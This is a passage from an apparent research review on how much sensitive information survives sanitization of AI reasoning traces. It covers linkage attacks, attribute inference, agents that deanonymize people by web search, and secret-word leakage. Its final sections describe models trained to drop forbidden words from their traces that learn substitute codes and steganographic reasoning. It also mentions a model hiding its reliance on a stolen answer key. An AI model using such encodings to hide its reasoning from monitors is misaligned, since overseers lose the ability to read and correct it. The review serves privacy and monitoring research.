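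The risk also depends on how many details it takes to make a record unique. *Microdata* describes software that searches for "special uniques", records that stay unique when some of the variables are ignored. These records are more likely than other unique records to be unique in the population too. The cathedral organist is an extreme case, since one detail is enough to find her. If a patient stands out only through a combination of six ordinary details, other people in the population probably share that combination.

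All of these formulas need a fixed list of key variables, which traces lack. Treating every phrase as a key variable would make every trace unique, so k-anonymity would be useless. The alternative is to run a linkage attack on the text and count the correct links.

### A linkage attack on sanitized text

Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, ran such an attack on two text collections, neither of which contains reasoning traces. MedQA contains questions from the US medical licensing exam, each with a short patient description, and WildChat contains real conversations between users and ChatGPT.

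Xin and colleagues first had a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, split every document into claims, each containing one piece of information. They gave the attacker three random claims from a document, paraphrased because someone who knows a patient rarely knows the exact wording of the medical record. For each claim, a retrieval model called GRIT used embeddings to find the closest claim in the sanitized collection. The attacker then linked the claims to the sanitized document with the most matches.

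The second step measured how much information the link revealed. Llama checked each claim in the original document against the linked document and rated it on a three-point scale, from identical information to no support. It rated each claim five times, and the most common rating was used. The average across claims, rescaled from 0 to 1, is the semantic distance. A distance of 0 means the linked document contains all the information in the original, and 1 means it contains none of it. Three of the researchers also rated 580 claims by hand, and the model's ratings correlated closely with theirs.

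They tested these ways of sanitizing text:

- Microsoft's Azure tool finds names, dates and other identifiers and replaces them with asterisks.
- In "sanitize and paraphrase", GPT‑4o removes personal details and then rewords the text.
- Span sanitization finds passages in which people disclose something about themselves and makes them vaguer.
- In iterative anonymization, GPT‑4o tries to infer eight attributes, such as age and occupation, and edits the text to prevent the inference. It does this three times.
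- For data synthesis, GPT‑2 trains on the private records and writes new ones, with or without differential privacy.

| Sanitizer | MedQA: correct links | MedQA: distance | MedQA: exam accuracy | WildChat: correct links | WildChat: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 0.15 | 69% | 97% | 0.15 |
| Azure | 79% | 0.26 | 67% | 82% | 0.26 |
| Sanitize and paraphrase | 70% | 0.33 | 67% | 74% | 0.38 |
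| Span sanitization | 55% | 0.55 | 62% | 82% | 0.29 |
| Iterative anonymization | 54% | 0.53 | 62% | 65% | 0.46 |
| Synthesis | – | 0.52 | 61% | – | 0.83 |
| Synthesis, ε = 1024 | – | 0.90 | 42% | – | 0.88 |
| Synthesis, ε = 3 | – | 0.92 | 41% | – | 0.88 |

Exam accuracy is the share of questions that Llama answered correctly from the sanitized patient description. Synthetic records have no link rates because they need not derive from any single original.

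Xin and colleagues' best-known figure is that 74% of the information in the MedQA records could still be inferred after Azure's tool sanitized them. This is 1 minus the distance of 0.26. Unsanitized text scores only 85% on the same measure, because the attack links some documents wrongly and the rating model misses some claims that are present. Azure's tool therefore left 87% of the information the test could detect (74/85).

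The attacker's three claims alone, without any sanitized document, reveal 20% of the original information on MedQA and 35% on WildChat. Subtracting these figures as a baseline for guessing leaves 54 of 65 points on MedQA (83%) and 39 of 50 on WildChat (78%). When GPT‑4o replaced Llama on MedQA, with new claims for the attacker, the 74% figure rose to 82%.

None of these percentages is a rate of privacy failure, because the measure counts every claim equally. Most of a MedQA description consists of symptoms and test results. Azure's tool isn't designed to remove those, and the 67% exam accuracy shows that keeping them makes the text useful. The 79% link rate is stronger evidence of a problem, because symptoms become sensitive once an attacker knows whose they are.

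That link rate depends on what the attacker knows. The first three claims in a MedQA record tend to give the patient's age, sex and main complaint, and with these the attacker linked 62% of Azure's records. With the last three, which are often laboratory results, the rate was 82%, but an acquaintance is more likely to know the details in the first three. The rate also depends on the matching method. When Xin and colleagues replaced the embeddings with BM25, a search method based on shared words, and kept the voting, the rate on Azure's records dropped from 79% to 36%. A developer who tested only with BM25 would have underestimated the link rate by more than half.

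Differential privacy lowered the recoverable share to about 10% but made the synthetic text much less useful. A smaller privacy budget, ε, gives a stronger guarantee but adds more noise in training. Even at ε = 1024, an extremely loose setting, Llama answered only 42% of the exam questions correctly from the synthetic descriptions, compared with 44% with no description. Ratings of the text's coherence fell by 36%. On WildChat, the mix of conversation topics drifted further from the original as ε shrank, and at ε = 3 it was a worse match than an even spread over all topics.

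Tightening ε from 1024 to 3 made almost no difference to the MedQA distance, so the apparent protection may come mostly from the damage this kind of training did to the model's writing rather than from the formal guarantee. GPT‑2 is also a small model from 2019, and a modern model's writing might suffer less. Synthesis would be little use to a safety monitor in any case, because it produces typical traces, not a record of a particular run.

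### Attackers that search the web

Xin and colleagues' attacker needed three facts about a person and a fixed collection to search, but agents with web access need neither. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), Ko and colleagues gave agents redacted records of people's interactions with AI and let them search for outside evidence without a list of candidates. Some of the records were interviews in which scientists described how they use AI. The correct identities weren't fully known, so the researchers counted an identification only when several cues in the text and outside evidence both supported the name.

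*AGENTDOXX* (Wen and Li, 2026) solved the problem of unknown identities by creating interviews for people who could be named. The study used 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum and linked to pages about their work. A language model wrote an interview with each person based on those pages, and reviewers removed direct identifiers. Agents could then run up to ten searches per interview, but results from the forum itself were blocked. The best five of 15 configurations named the right person in 47% to 48% of the interviews. Without searching, three models with public weights named the right person in 15% to 28% of the interviews, using what they had learned in training.

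The agents were also good at judging their own guesses. For the six strongest configurations with web access, 18% to 45% of all the names they proposed were correct, compared with 89% to 97% of the names they marked as high-confidence. An attacker can therefore run such an agent on thousands of logs and keep only the confident answers, without checking each one by hand.

Wen and Li tried several defences on 143 interviews, all of which at least one configuration had already solved:

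| Defence | Mean accuracy of the attackers |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original redaction | 75% |
| Masking named entities | 62% |
| Masking and paraphrasing | 46% |
| Removing passages that earlier attacks had relied on | 35% |
| Replacing true details with false ones | 34% |
| Instructing the attacker to respect privacy | 22% |

After masking, at least one attacker still succeeded on 85% of these interviews. A job description, a project and a time period can together identify someone even without a name. False details worked better than masking, although some models detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors.

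The privacy instruction had the largest effect on the agents' answers, but much less effect on what they found out. Under this instruction, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview named nobody, yet its searches still found the right person in 62% of the interviews, and the name remained in the search log.

These rates are too high to apply to ordinary logs because everyone in the test had chosen to publish details about themselves and all the interviews were synthetic. When Wen and Li examined 1,250 real interviews released by Anthropic, they verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. Their search used a smaller model and counted only confirmed matches, so the true risk was probably higher. The gap between this rate and the test results still suggests that an agent wouldn't identify half of a clinic's patients. Patients with an unusual job and a web page are most at risk.

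### Linking text to the agent that wrote it

Redaction removes words, but patterns across the whole text can also reveal its source. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, deliberately planted such patterns in texts written jointly by groups of four to six agents. A secret key for each agent shifted its word choices too slightly for a reader to notice. An auditor with all the keys could then estimate which agent had written each stretch of text, and attributed 82% to 87% of the tokens correctly.

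Nian and colleagues then replaced names, email addresses and other personal information with placeholders. Attribution hardly changed in seven of nine settings and dropped slightly in the other two, both with six agents. Redaction changes only a few of the hundreds of tokens over which the signal builds up. Heavier rewriting lowered attribution more. Translating the text into Chinese and back lowered it by five to six percentage points, as did replacing a tenth of the segments with text that had no signal.

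The texts were conversations between agents, so this isn't evidence about reasoning traces either, and the researchers had planted the signal themselves. But it does show that removing sensitive words can leave a hidden pattern almost intact. A simpler statistical method that needed no keys could also tell the agents apart. It compared passages with a profile of each agent and got about 75% right. Two language models that had only the text got less than a third right. How well an attacker can link a text to its author therefore depends heavily on the method or model used.

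### When a link counts as recovery

Correctly linking a sanitized trace to its source task may not reveal what was omitted. Suppose a coding agent has worked on 500 tasks, only one of which involves a date parser, and an editor deletes every remark in which the agent considers tampering with the tests. An embedding model will still match the edited trace to its task because the trace is full of dates. But the task description only asks for a working parser, so the match doesn't show the attacker that the agent considered tampering.

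Linking a trace to its source counts as recovery if the source reveals the omitted content. The link would have counted if the attacker had linked the trace to the project's change history and found the altered tests there. If the omitted content is a person's name, finding that person is recovery by definition. Otherwise, the link counts only if it is based on clues to the omitted content, such as a leftover comment that the checker reads only the last line.

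Linking a trace to a revealing source may add little new information. Someone who has the pharmacy's file already knows who takes HIV drugs, so they learn only that this trace is about one of those people, plus anything else the trace contains.

To find out whether links depend on the sensitive information or on other details, the tester can build a pool of paired prompts that differ only in that information. The clinic could take 100 patients and write two prompts for each, identical except that only one includes the HIV diagnosis. For each patient, it runs the model on one of the two prompts, chosen at random, sanitizes the trace and asks the attacker to find the matching prompt among all 200. Suppose the attacker finds the right patient 90% of the time and, in those cases, the right version 52% of the time. About 47% of the links are then correct, against 0.5% for blind guessing. Guessing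 between the two versions would be right 50% of the time, so the editor has hidden the diagnosis, and the links come almost entirely from details that identify the patient, such as her age and her organ playing. If the attacker chose the right version 80% of the time, clues to the diagnosis would have survived as well, and removing the mention of organ playing from the trace wouldn't be enough.

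## Guessing omitted content from what remains, and scoring the guesses

An attacker who can't link a trace to its source can still guess omitted details from the remaining text, which is called attribute inference. For example, a reader who knows some pharmacology can guess at a patient's diagnosis from "her current medicines rule out simvastatin" without learning who she is. How well attribute inference seems to work depends heavily on how the tester asks for the guess and scores it.

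### Three ways to ask

In free guessing, the reader sees the text and has to name the omitted content without a list of options. This comes closest to what a stranger with a leaked log would do. A reader is unlikely to pick the right answer by luck from thousands of possibilities, so even a few correct guesses are strong evidence of a leak. Wrong guesses are much weaker evidence that nothing leaked, because a reader who narrows an omitted diagnosis down to HIV or hepatitis and then picks the wrong one scores zero, the same as a reader with no idea.

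A forced choice is a more sensitive test. The tester shows the reader two texts and asks which one goes with a given secret, for instance which trace concerns the patient with HIV. A reader who has learned nothing will be right half the time, so even a weak signal shows up over enough trials. But the tester has already told the reader the secret, which a real attacker would have to work out. Forced choices can therefore show a developer whether any signal survives, but not how often an outsider would succeed.

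For a long document with many facts, a tester can list every fact a reader could learn from the original, then ask a model which of them it can still infer from the sanitized version. Unlike the other two attacks, this proposition check also measures how much harmless information the sanitizer destroyed.

*Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker that guessed the values of 15 fixed attributes, such as age and occupation, for every person mentioned in court judgments and synthetic online posts. Even where a method had masked over 90% of the personal details, it protected as little as 33% of the information against inference. Methods that concentrated on one person also left the other people in the document more exposed. A clinic could easily make the same mistake if it focused on the patient when sanitizing a trace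 that also mentions the patient's husband.

### Proposition checks in RedacBench

*RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) collects 514 texts, most of them emails from the Enron corporation and from Hillary Clinton's time as secretary of state. It breaks the texts down into 8,053 propositions, including some that are implied but not stated. If a writer mentions attending a meeting at a certain company, one proposition might be that the writer works there. A set of security policies determines which propositions are sensitive. The security score is the percentage of sensitive propositions that a reader can no longer infer, and the utility score is the percentage of non-sensitive propositions that a reader can still infer.

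Most of the scores below are for redaction by GPT‑4.1. "Rewriting" means the model lists the policy violations and then replaces them with vaguer wording, so a name might become "the employee".

| Method | Security | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Masking words | 36.4% | 82.0% |
| Rewriting once | 68.2% | 55.1% |
| Rewriting twice | 77.0% | 44.4% |
| Redaction by hand, keeping the most | 62.8% | 85.2% |
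| Redaction by hand, removing the most | 72.6% | 57.5% |

The researchers did the redaction by hand, presumably with the list of propositions in mind, so an ordinary editor might not match their result. It still shows that the automatic methods destroy more harmless information than necessary.

The percentages depend heavily on the judge model. GPT‑4.1‑mini judged what a reader could still infer. When Jeon and colleagues gave the same masked texts to GPT‑5 instead, the security score rose from 36.4% to 86.6% and utility fell from 82.0% to 36.8%. They attribute this to larger models applying stricter criteria. The methods ranked in the same order under every judge, so the benchmark can rank sanitizers, but a developer shouldn't quote one of its scores as the share of secrets that are safe.

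Jeon and colleagues tested their judge and found error rates of only 1.45% and 2.62%. But those rates come from clear cases, where the text was either a complete original or had lost all the evidence for a proposition. Redaction mostly produces unclear cases. If masking turns "Patti deserves an award" into "[Redacted] deserves an award", one judge may classify the proposition about Patti as preserved and another may classify it as lost.

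The judge is instructed to accept only what the text states or necessarily implies, and never to use outside knowledge, which is a further problem for using the method on traces. The remark about simvastatin would pass as safe, because connecting it to HIV takes knowledge of pharmacology and the connection isn't certain. A tester should instead ask the judge for a probability, and compare it with the probability the same judge gives after seeing only the prompt.

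### Secret words in stories

In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (May 2026), Holtzman and West gave a model a secret word, told it not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. A reader, by default the same model, then tried to recover the word through free guesses and forced choices.

The stories never contained the secret word, but they were often about the thing it named. When the secret was "violin", Claude Sonnet 4.6 described "a stringed instrument, slender and elegant". When it was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase every evening to polish a great lens.

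A stronger instruction required the model to avoid all themes, imagery and word choices associated with the secret. When the secret was "patience", Opus wrote about a man who smashes plates and drives at over ninety.

| Model | Forced choice, told not to reveal | Forced choice, told to avoid all associations | Free guesses correct, told not to reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% | 8 of 30 |
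| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% | 14 of 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% | 13 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% | 8 of 30 |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% | 1 of 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% | 0 of 30 |
| GPT‑5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% | 1 of 30 |

In the free-guessing test, the reader had up to 20 attempts per story to name the word. It succeeded in 45 of 210 cases when the writer had the milder instruction and in 2 of 210 when the writer had the stronger one. A tester who relied on free guesses would conclude that the stronger instruction had almost solved the problem.

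The forced choices don't support that. A reader with no information would score about 50%, but under the stronger instruction six of the seven models scored below 31%. The secret still shapes the text, but by pushing it away from the secret's meaning. A story written to strictly avoid "patience" ends up further from patience than a story written to avoid "violin", so a reader who looks for the closer match usually picks the wrong one.

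### Distance from chance

GPT‑5.4's score of 8.8% is the most informative in the table, because an attacker who knew to reverse its answers would be right 91.2% of the time.

Information theory puts scores above and below 50% on one scale. A reader who has to choose between two equally likely answers starts with one bit of uncertainty. Suppose the reader is then right with probability p, and makes errors equally often whichever answer is correct. The remaining uncertainty is

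H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

and the reader's choice has supplied 1 − H(p) bits.

| Accuracy | Distance from 50% | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 79.3% | 29.3 points | 0.26 bits |
| 60% | 10 points | 0.03 bits |
| 47.5% | 2.5 points | 0.002 bits |
| 26.7% | 23.3 points | 0.16 bits |
| 8.8% | 41.2 points | 0.57 bits |

So 8.8% carries about twice as much information as 79.3%. Near 50%, doubling the distance from 50% roughly quadruples the information, which is why an accuracy of 60% carries so little. Measuring in bits can also change a comparison between sanitized and raw traces. In the earlier coding agent example, the sanitized trace kept 60% of the raw trace's gain in accuracy. It would keep about 46% of the gain in bits if both answers were equally likely and the errors were symmetric.

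An attacker can gain the 0.57 bits only after learning from other data that the answers need reversing. Random guessing might score 42% on one set of stories and 58% on another, and a tester who reverses any score below 50% will wrongly find a leak both times. The attacker should use stories with known secrets to decide whether to reverse the answers, then keep to that decision on new stories.

These practice stories have to match the real ones closely, because the direction isn't fixed for a given model. GPT‑5.4 scored 42% when Holtzman and West put the secret in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and 56% when they put it in the user's message.

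Holtzman and West also tried telling the reader to look for topics the writer seemed to be avoiding. This raised Opus's accuracy from 25.0% to 59.5%, but reversing its original answers would have given 75%. Only Grok did about as well with the hint as with reversal. A few labelled examples, which could reveal that the answers need reversing, could therefore help an attacker more than a clever prompt.

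The formula fails when one answer is much more common than the other. If 90% of a clinic's patients don't have HIV, a reader who always answers "no" will be right 90% of the time, and the formula would give 0.53 bits when the true figure is zero. The tester then needs the full table of right and wrong answers for each group of patients.

### What 420 trials are worth

Each forced-choice score for the five main models rests on about 420 trials, and Holtzman and West report most of the scores as significant at p < 0.001. Their test treats the trials as independent, but they aren't, because they all reuse the same 15 stories, one for each secret word. The 15 words make 105 pairs, and each pair gives four trials because the tester can ask for either word and can show either story first. (Showing both orders is sensible, since DeepSeek picked the first story 76% of the time in trials with only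 one order.) Each story therefore appears in 56 trials, so a single revealing story, such as one about a violin, can produce dozens of correct answers.

GPT‑5.4's accuracy varied widely from word to word. It was right about "entropy" 100% of the time, "justice" 86%, "copper" 4%, and "bracket" 0%.

If the trials were independent, the 95% interval for Llama's 79.3% would run from 75% to 83%. Under the pessimistic assumption that they carry only as much information as 15 independent trials, it would run from 54% to 93%. GPT‑5.4's 41.9% under the milder instruction would then have an interval from 21% to 66% and could easily be chance, so the evidence that its stories reveal secrets under that instruction is weak. Its 8.8% under the stronger instruction would still be distinguishable from chance, with an interval from 2% to 33%.

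Repeating the test with new words gives better evidence than the p-values. Holtzman and West did this with 15 nouns drawn at random from a frequency list, including "cheek" and "banker". Llama, Opus, DeepSeek and Sonnet scored between 60% and 70%. The effect seems real for these models but smaller for ordinary words than for evocative ones like "lighthouse".

### Size, length and decoys

Larger models generally scored higher. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters scored at chance, while one with 70 billion scored 84%. Among Google's Gemma models, the score rose from 59% at 4 billion parameters to 83% or 84% at 12 and 27 billion. Holtzman and West suggest that larger models pay closer attention to the system prompt and write more varied stories. However, if each model read its own stories, as in the default set-up, the small models may have scored low because they were worse at guessing,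 not because their stories revealed less. The choice of reader does affect the score, since Opus got 87% on DeepSeek's stories and DeepSeek itself got 78%.

Short jokes of about 12 words revealed nothing about the secret. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of its 15 secrets. When Holtzman and West asked for jokes of about 450 words, Sonnet and DeepSeek scored 70% or more. But length can't be the whole explanation, because essays of about 380 words stayed near chance for every model except Llama. The essays had a fixed five-paragraph structure. A story requires more choices about setting, characters and imagery, and the secret can influence each of them.

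Adding a decoy word made the secret harder to detect for some models. In this version of the test, the prompt included a second word for the model to focus on instead of the secret, with an instruction to mention neither. With Llama, accuracy on the real secret fell to 51%, while the decoy became detectable at 71%. Accuracy on the real secret fell by 16 to 19 points for DeepSeek and Opus, but the decoy hardly helped for Sonnet. In 75 free-guessing trials, the reader named the real secret 12 times and the decoy 9 times, but never both for one story. A decoy takes little effort to add, but an attacker who knew which one the developer had used could discount it.

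Sometimes a reader can identify the omitted word only by comparing several texts. Under the stronger instruction, Sonnet set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, including stories in which it was hiding "copper" and "entropy". It set the story in which it was hiding "lighthouse" in a hospital waiting room. A reader could not have guessed the word from that story alone, but could have noticed that its setting differed from the usual one by reading the whole set.

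### Notes that give away a deletion

A sanitizer can also reveal the omitted content by announcing what it has left out. Zhang, Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *Nothing to See Here*, studied this in documents that models write for a third party. In one real conversation, a user asked a model to remove a password from some code before sharing it. The model deleted the password and added a comment saying that it had removed it, with the password quoted in full. (Zhang and colleagues call such a remark a "revision trace", but it has nothing to do with a reasoning trace, so "deletion note" is clearer.)

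RevLeakBench, a benchmark from September 2026, tested six models on 100 writing tasks. In the main condition, the user asked the model to include an item and then withdrew it with "Actually, don't mention that one." About half of the resulting documents, counting remarks around the text, contained a deletion note. A second model was given only the document and had to name what the writer had omitted or answer "unknown". It recovered the withdrawn item from about 13% of the documents.

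This figure comes from free guessing and is more likely to be too low than too high. When two people answered the same question about 375 documents, they named the withdrawn item in 8.2% of the cases they agreed on, compared with 6.6% for the model. Many of the model's wrong answers gave the right category but not the specific item.

Zhang and colleagues sort deletion notes into levels that they base on the distinction between identity and attribute disclosure in statistical disclosure control.

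| Level | Example | Share of documents in conversations | Share when the model worked as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying | "I removed the password", followed by the password | 14.7% | 12.3% |
| Descriptive | "I removed the medical detail" | 14.2% | 11.4% |
| Process-only | "I removed that one" | 22.9% | 13.9% |

The borrowing is rather loose, since an identifying note reveals the fact itself, which is closer to attribute disclosure. The levels are still useful because they separate leaks that a single recovery rate would combine. In one task, a user withdrew a family member's fertility appointment from a schedule meant for a friend. GLM‑5.2's message to the friend said it would "leave the Maya IVF retrieval out". GPT‑5.5 wrote only that it would "leave that off the shared schedule", and the reader answered "unknown".

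Even the lower levels can leak information. "I removed the medical detail" reveals to the friend that there is something medical to ask about, and even "I removed that one" shows an attacker which documents to examine more closely. Models also produce vague pointers of this kind without being asked to delete anything. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes answers that follow a hint from a stolen answer key but credit it to "the given information". A monitor who read only such an answer would know that the model had relied on something in the prompt, but not what.

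### Controls for deletion notes

Some documents routinely mention exclusions. Even when the user never asked for anything to be left out, an automatic check flagged 24.5% of the replies as containing a deletion note. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared each withdrawal with controls that had the same task and the same item to leave out, but a different conversation.

| What the user did | Documents with a deletion note | Withdrawn item recovered |
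|---|---|---|
| Excluded the item at the start, in a conversation of the same length | 33.2% | 4.3% |
| Excluded the item in the last message | 48.7% | 5.9% |
| Asked for the item, then withdrew it | 64.6% | 14.7% |

A late request to leave something out produces more notes than an early one, but hardly more recoveries. Recovery more than doubles when the user first asks for the item and then changes their mind. If a clinic names the diagnosis in its prompt and then forbids the model to mention it, its case is closer to the first two rows than to the third.

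To test whether the notes revealed the items, Zhang and colleagues made two copies of each of 1,239 documents. They deleted the sentence containing the note from one copy and an unrelated sentence of similar length from the other. The reader had recovered the item from 303 of the originals. It recovered 24 items after they deleted the note and 293 after they deleted the unrelated sentence, so nearly all of the recoveries depended on the sentence containing the note.

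The same test would work well on reasoning traces. If an attacker can guess the diagnosis from the clinic's traces, the tester can delete the sentence about simvastatin from one copy and a sentence about diet from another. If the attacker's accuracy drops only on the first copy, the simvastatin sentence is the leak. If accuracy barely changes whichever sentence the tester deletes, the information is probably spread across the text, as it was in the stories, and cutting single sentences won't remove it. The test only shows what the attacker relies on, and the model itself may rely on something else.

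### Adding up weak clues

An attacker with several traces about the same patient can combine them. Suppose a reader guesses from each trace whether the patient has HIV and is right 70% of the time, which is worth only 0.12 bits. With five traces and independent errors, the majority is right if at least three of the guesses are right:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

With 15 traces the figure is 95%.

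The attacker can also be more confident when the majority is larger. If the two answers were equally likely at the start, each guess multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by 7/3. A vote of three to two leaves the attacker 70% sure, the same as with a single trace. A vote of four to one gives odds of about 13 to 1, or 93%, and a unanimous vote gives 99%. The vote would be four to one or better for just over half of patients, and the attacker could act only on those.

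All of this depends on the errors being independent, which they may be if they come from chance differences in wording. But suppose the reader takes every mention of a simvastatin interaction as a sign of HIV, and a patient is actually on a long course of an antifungal drug. Then the reader will make the same mistake on all five traces, and having fifty would not help. A tester can check for this by measuring the accuracy of the pooled guess on patients with known diagnoses, instead of calculating it from the accuracy on single traces.

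Pooling also lowers accuracy when the reader is wrong more often than right. If the reader is right only 30% of the time on each trace, the majority of five will be right 16% of the time. The attacker could reverse these guesses too, but only after learning from other patients that they are usually wrong. The attacker also has to know that the five traces concern the same person, which may require a linkage attack.

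### From stories and documents to reasoning traces

The stories and documents were not reasoning traces. The forbidden word never appeared in the stories, but models told to keep a word out of their traces have often failed to do so. In March 2026, OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models on instructions about their traces, such as avoiding certain keywords or writing only in lowercase. No frontier model complied more than 15.4% of the time. The abstract of *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied only 5% of the time with instructions like solving a genetics problem without writing "chromosome". If the word appears in the trace, an attacker can read it there instead of inferring it from the rest.

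Personal data show the same pattern. In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026), models from four families revealed protected records in the trace but not in the answer in 3% to 49% of complete replies. Instructing the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference for any of them. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) also found personal data from the prompt resurfacing in traces, but it counted only direct repeats and left paraphrased leaks to future work. The story experiments might help fill that gap if their results carry over.

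The gap matters more as models get better at leaving things out. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, recent models are better than earlier ones at omitting specified content from their reasoning, but struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) found that this ability is largely separate from other kinds of control over a trace. Across 12 models, those that were good at avoiding words were mostly no better, and often worse, at adding phrases or changing the style. An average score for following instructions could therefore stay low while the ability to omit improves.

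Before using the story results to predict what readers can infer from a trace, a tester would have to show that omitted content influences traces in a similar way. The influence could be weaker in a trace. A story leaves the writer free to choose almost everything, and the secret is nearly the only thing in the prompt. A trace has to follow its task, and a similar constraint, the fixed structure of the essays, seems to have kept most models from revealing the secret. The influence could also be stronger, because the diagnosis affects which drug is safe, while "violin" doesn't affect how good a story is. A model can avoid the word "HIV" much more easily than it can avoid every consequence of the diagnosis and still recommend the right drug.

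In the story test, a reader without the stories could do no better than 50%. The clinic's prompt may list medicines that already point to HIV, so the prompt-only baseline and the control traces matter more here. Each patient should count as one case, however many trials the tester makes from the traces. The tester should also settle the direction of the answers on one group of patients before scoring a different group.

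If a model omits the forbidden word only 5% of the time and testers discard every other trace, the remaining traces will mostly come from questions on which the model hardly needed the word, and they will look safer than they are. It is better to report how often the word appears across all the traces, then delete it from the traces that contain it and run the attack on those too, keeping the two groups separate.

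Results that hold for traces written under an instruction to omit content may not hold for a model that learned to omit it during training. The readers in these experiments could rely on ordinary associations, such as the one between a great lens and a lighthouse. If training has led a model to use its own substitute words, a reader would first need examples to learn what they mean.

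## Traces from models trained to leave content out

Suppose a developer trains a model to track coin flips, rewarding correct answers and penalizing the words "heads" and "tails" in its traces. Training then favours any strategy that gives correct answers without using those words. For example, if a correct answer earns 1 point and using either word loses 0.4 points, the model gets the full point only when it answers correctly and avoids both words.

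| What the model does | Correct answers | Penalty | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "heads" and "tails" | 98% | 0.4 | 0.58 |
| Stops tracking the coin and guesses | 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Tracks the coin using other words | 98% | 0 | 0.98 |
| Tracks the coin inside the network | up to 98% | 0 | up to 0.98 |

Developers who penalize talk of cheating hope the cheating will stop. The equivalent here is giving up on the coin, which earns the least. A penalty on the word "cheat" leaves the reward for cheating unchanged, so the behaviour should stop only if the model can't cheat without writing about it and finds no unpenalized way to do so.

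If the network can do the task without writing, the reward doesn't favour new words over internalized reasoning. OpenAI found in November 2026 that base models that predict text better also reason better without writing a trace, and that some architecture changes also improve this ability. Internalization will therefore probably become possible for more tasks.

### Three tasks with forbidden words

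In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) trained small models on three tasks to leave forbidden strings out of their reasoning traces. They used process supervision, which rewards or penalizes the reasoning as well as the answer, and a simple filter searched each trace for the strings. In the final experiments, the prompts included no suggested substitutes for them.

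In the first task, a model with 3 billion parameters multiplied two numbers, such as 234 and 789. Each time the filter banned the model's notation, the model switched to another that already meant multiplication. It replaced the asterisk with "times", then replaced "times" and a few similar words with the typesetting command for a multiplication dot. After Skaf and colleagues banned about 70 synonyms, the model used a different Unicode character that looks like an asterisk.

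The coin-flip task had no such synonyms. The prompt gave the coin's starting side and whether each flip landed on the same side as before. The model was forbidden to write "heads", "tails" or their initials, and it learned to write "R" for heads and "L" for tails. In other runs it used "S" and "D", or "P" and "D".

The model had difficulty finding a code. Only one of the three final runs reached the full reward, although Skaf and colleagues had adjusted the training to encourage the model to try new things. The model learned faster when the prompt suggested a code, such as "Sun" and "Moon", or when the researchers added ready-made solutions to the training data, so inventing a code was evidently much harder for it than using one.

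For the third task, a model with 7 billion parameters read stories and answered questions about what the characters believed, such as where one person thought another would look for a briefcase. The filter penalized certain characters' names. Skaf and colleagues regularly tested the model on stories with names it had never seen in training. It began to replace those names too, with nicknames, initials, Chinese transliterations, generic nouns and sometimes the unexplained name "Raz". The model had therefore learned to replace names in general, not just to use a list of substitutes.

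The evidence from this task is harder to interpret. The researchers identified the substitutes by reading the traces, and some published examples look more like confusion than coded references. In one, the model decides that "Sharon" in the question is a typo for "Samuel" and answers about Samuel instead. The model could also do the task reasonably well before training. But its scores dipped when the names almost disappeared, then recovered as substitutes became common, which suggests it needed some way to refer to the characters.

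In an early version of this experiment, the prompt asked for the final answer in lowercase, and the model started writing the characters' names in lowercase, which got them past the filter. Skaf and colleagues removed the instruction. Because a prompt can influence the code in this way, a reader trying to decode a trace should check the prompt's formatting rules for hints.

### Whether the model uses its substitutes

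The model might have tracked the coin internally without using the letters "R" and "L" in its trace. To test this, Skaf and colleagues wrote the beginning of the trace for 320 coin problems and let the model continue.

| Beginning of the trace | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing supplied | 98% |
| "Flip 1:" with no letter | 98% |
| "Flip 1: R" | 56% |
| "Flip 1: L" | 55% |

If both sides are equally common after the first flip, a supplied letter is wrong for half of the problems. A model that ignored the letter would still score 98%, and one that always trusted it would score about 50%. The observed scores imply that the model recovered from a wrong letter only about one time in eight. Skaf and colleagues also read the continuations and found that the model carried on as if the supplied letter were true. The model's answers therefore depended on the letters. Reporting scores separately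 for true and false letters would have tested this more directly, since those scores should have been near 98% and near zero, respectively.

The test shows that the model relied on the letters, but not that it would have failed without them. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) found that recent large models nearly solve this kind of problem with no written reasoning. A network only has to work out whether the number of changes is odd or even, and it can do this in parallel. Skaf's much smaller model may have needed the letters more. Skaf and colleagues report no test of whether the model relied on the multiplication signs or the names.

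### Substitute words as pseudonyms

Medical researchers who follow patients over several years often replace each name with a pseudonym, a code such as "patient 17" that stays the same in every record. The pseudonym hides who the patient is but shows which records belong to the same person. This keeps the data useful, but anyone who identifies patient 17 in one record has identified the patient in all of them.

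The letters in the coin traces work in the same way. Suppose a model writes this trace (invented, like the prompt):

> Start: R. Different side, so L. Same side, so L. Different side, so R.

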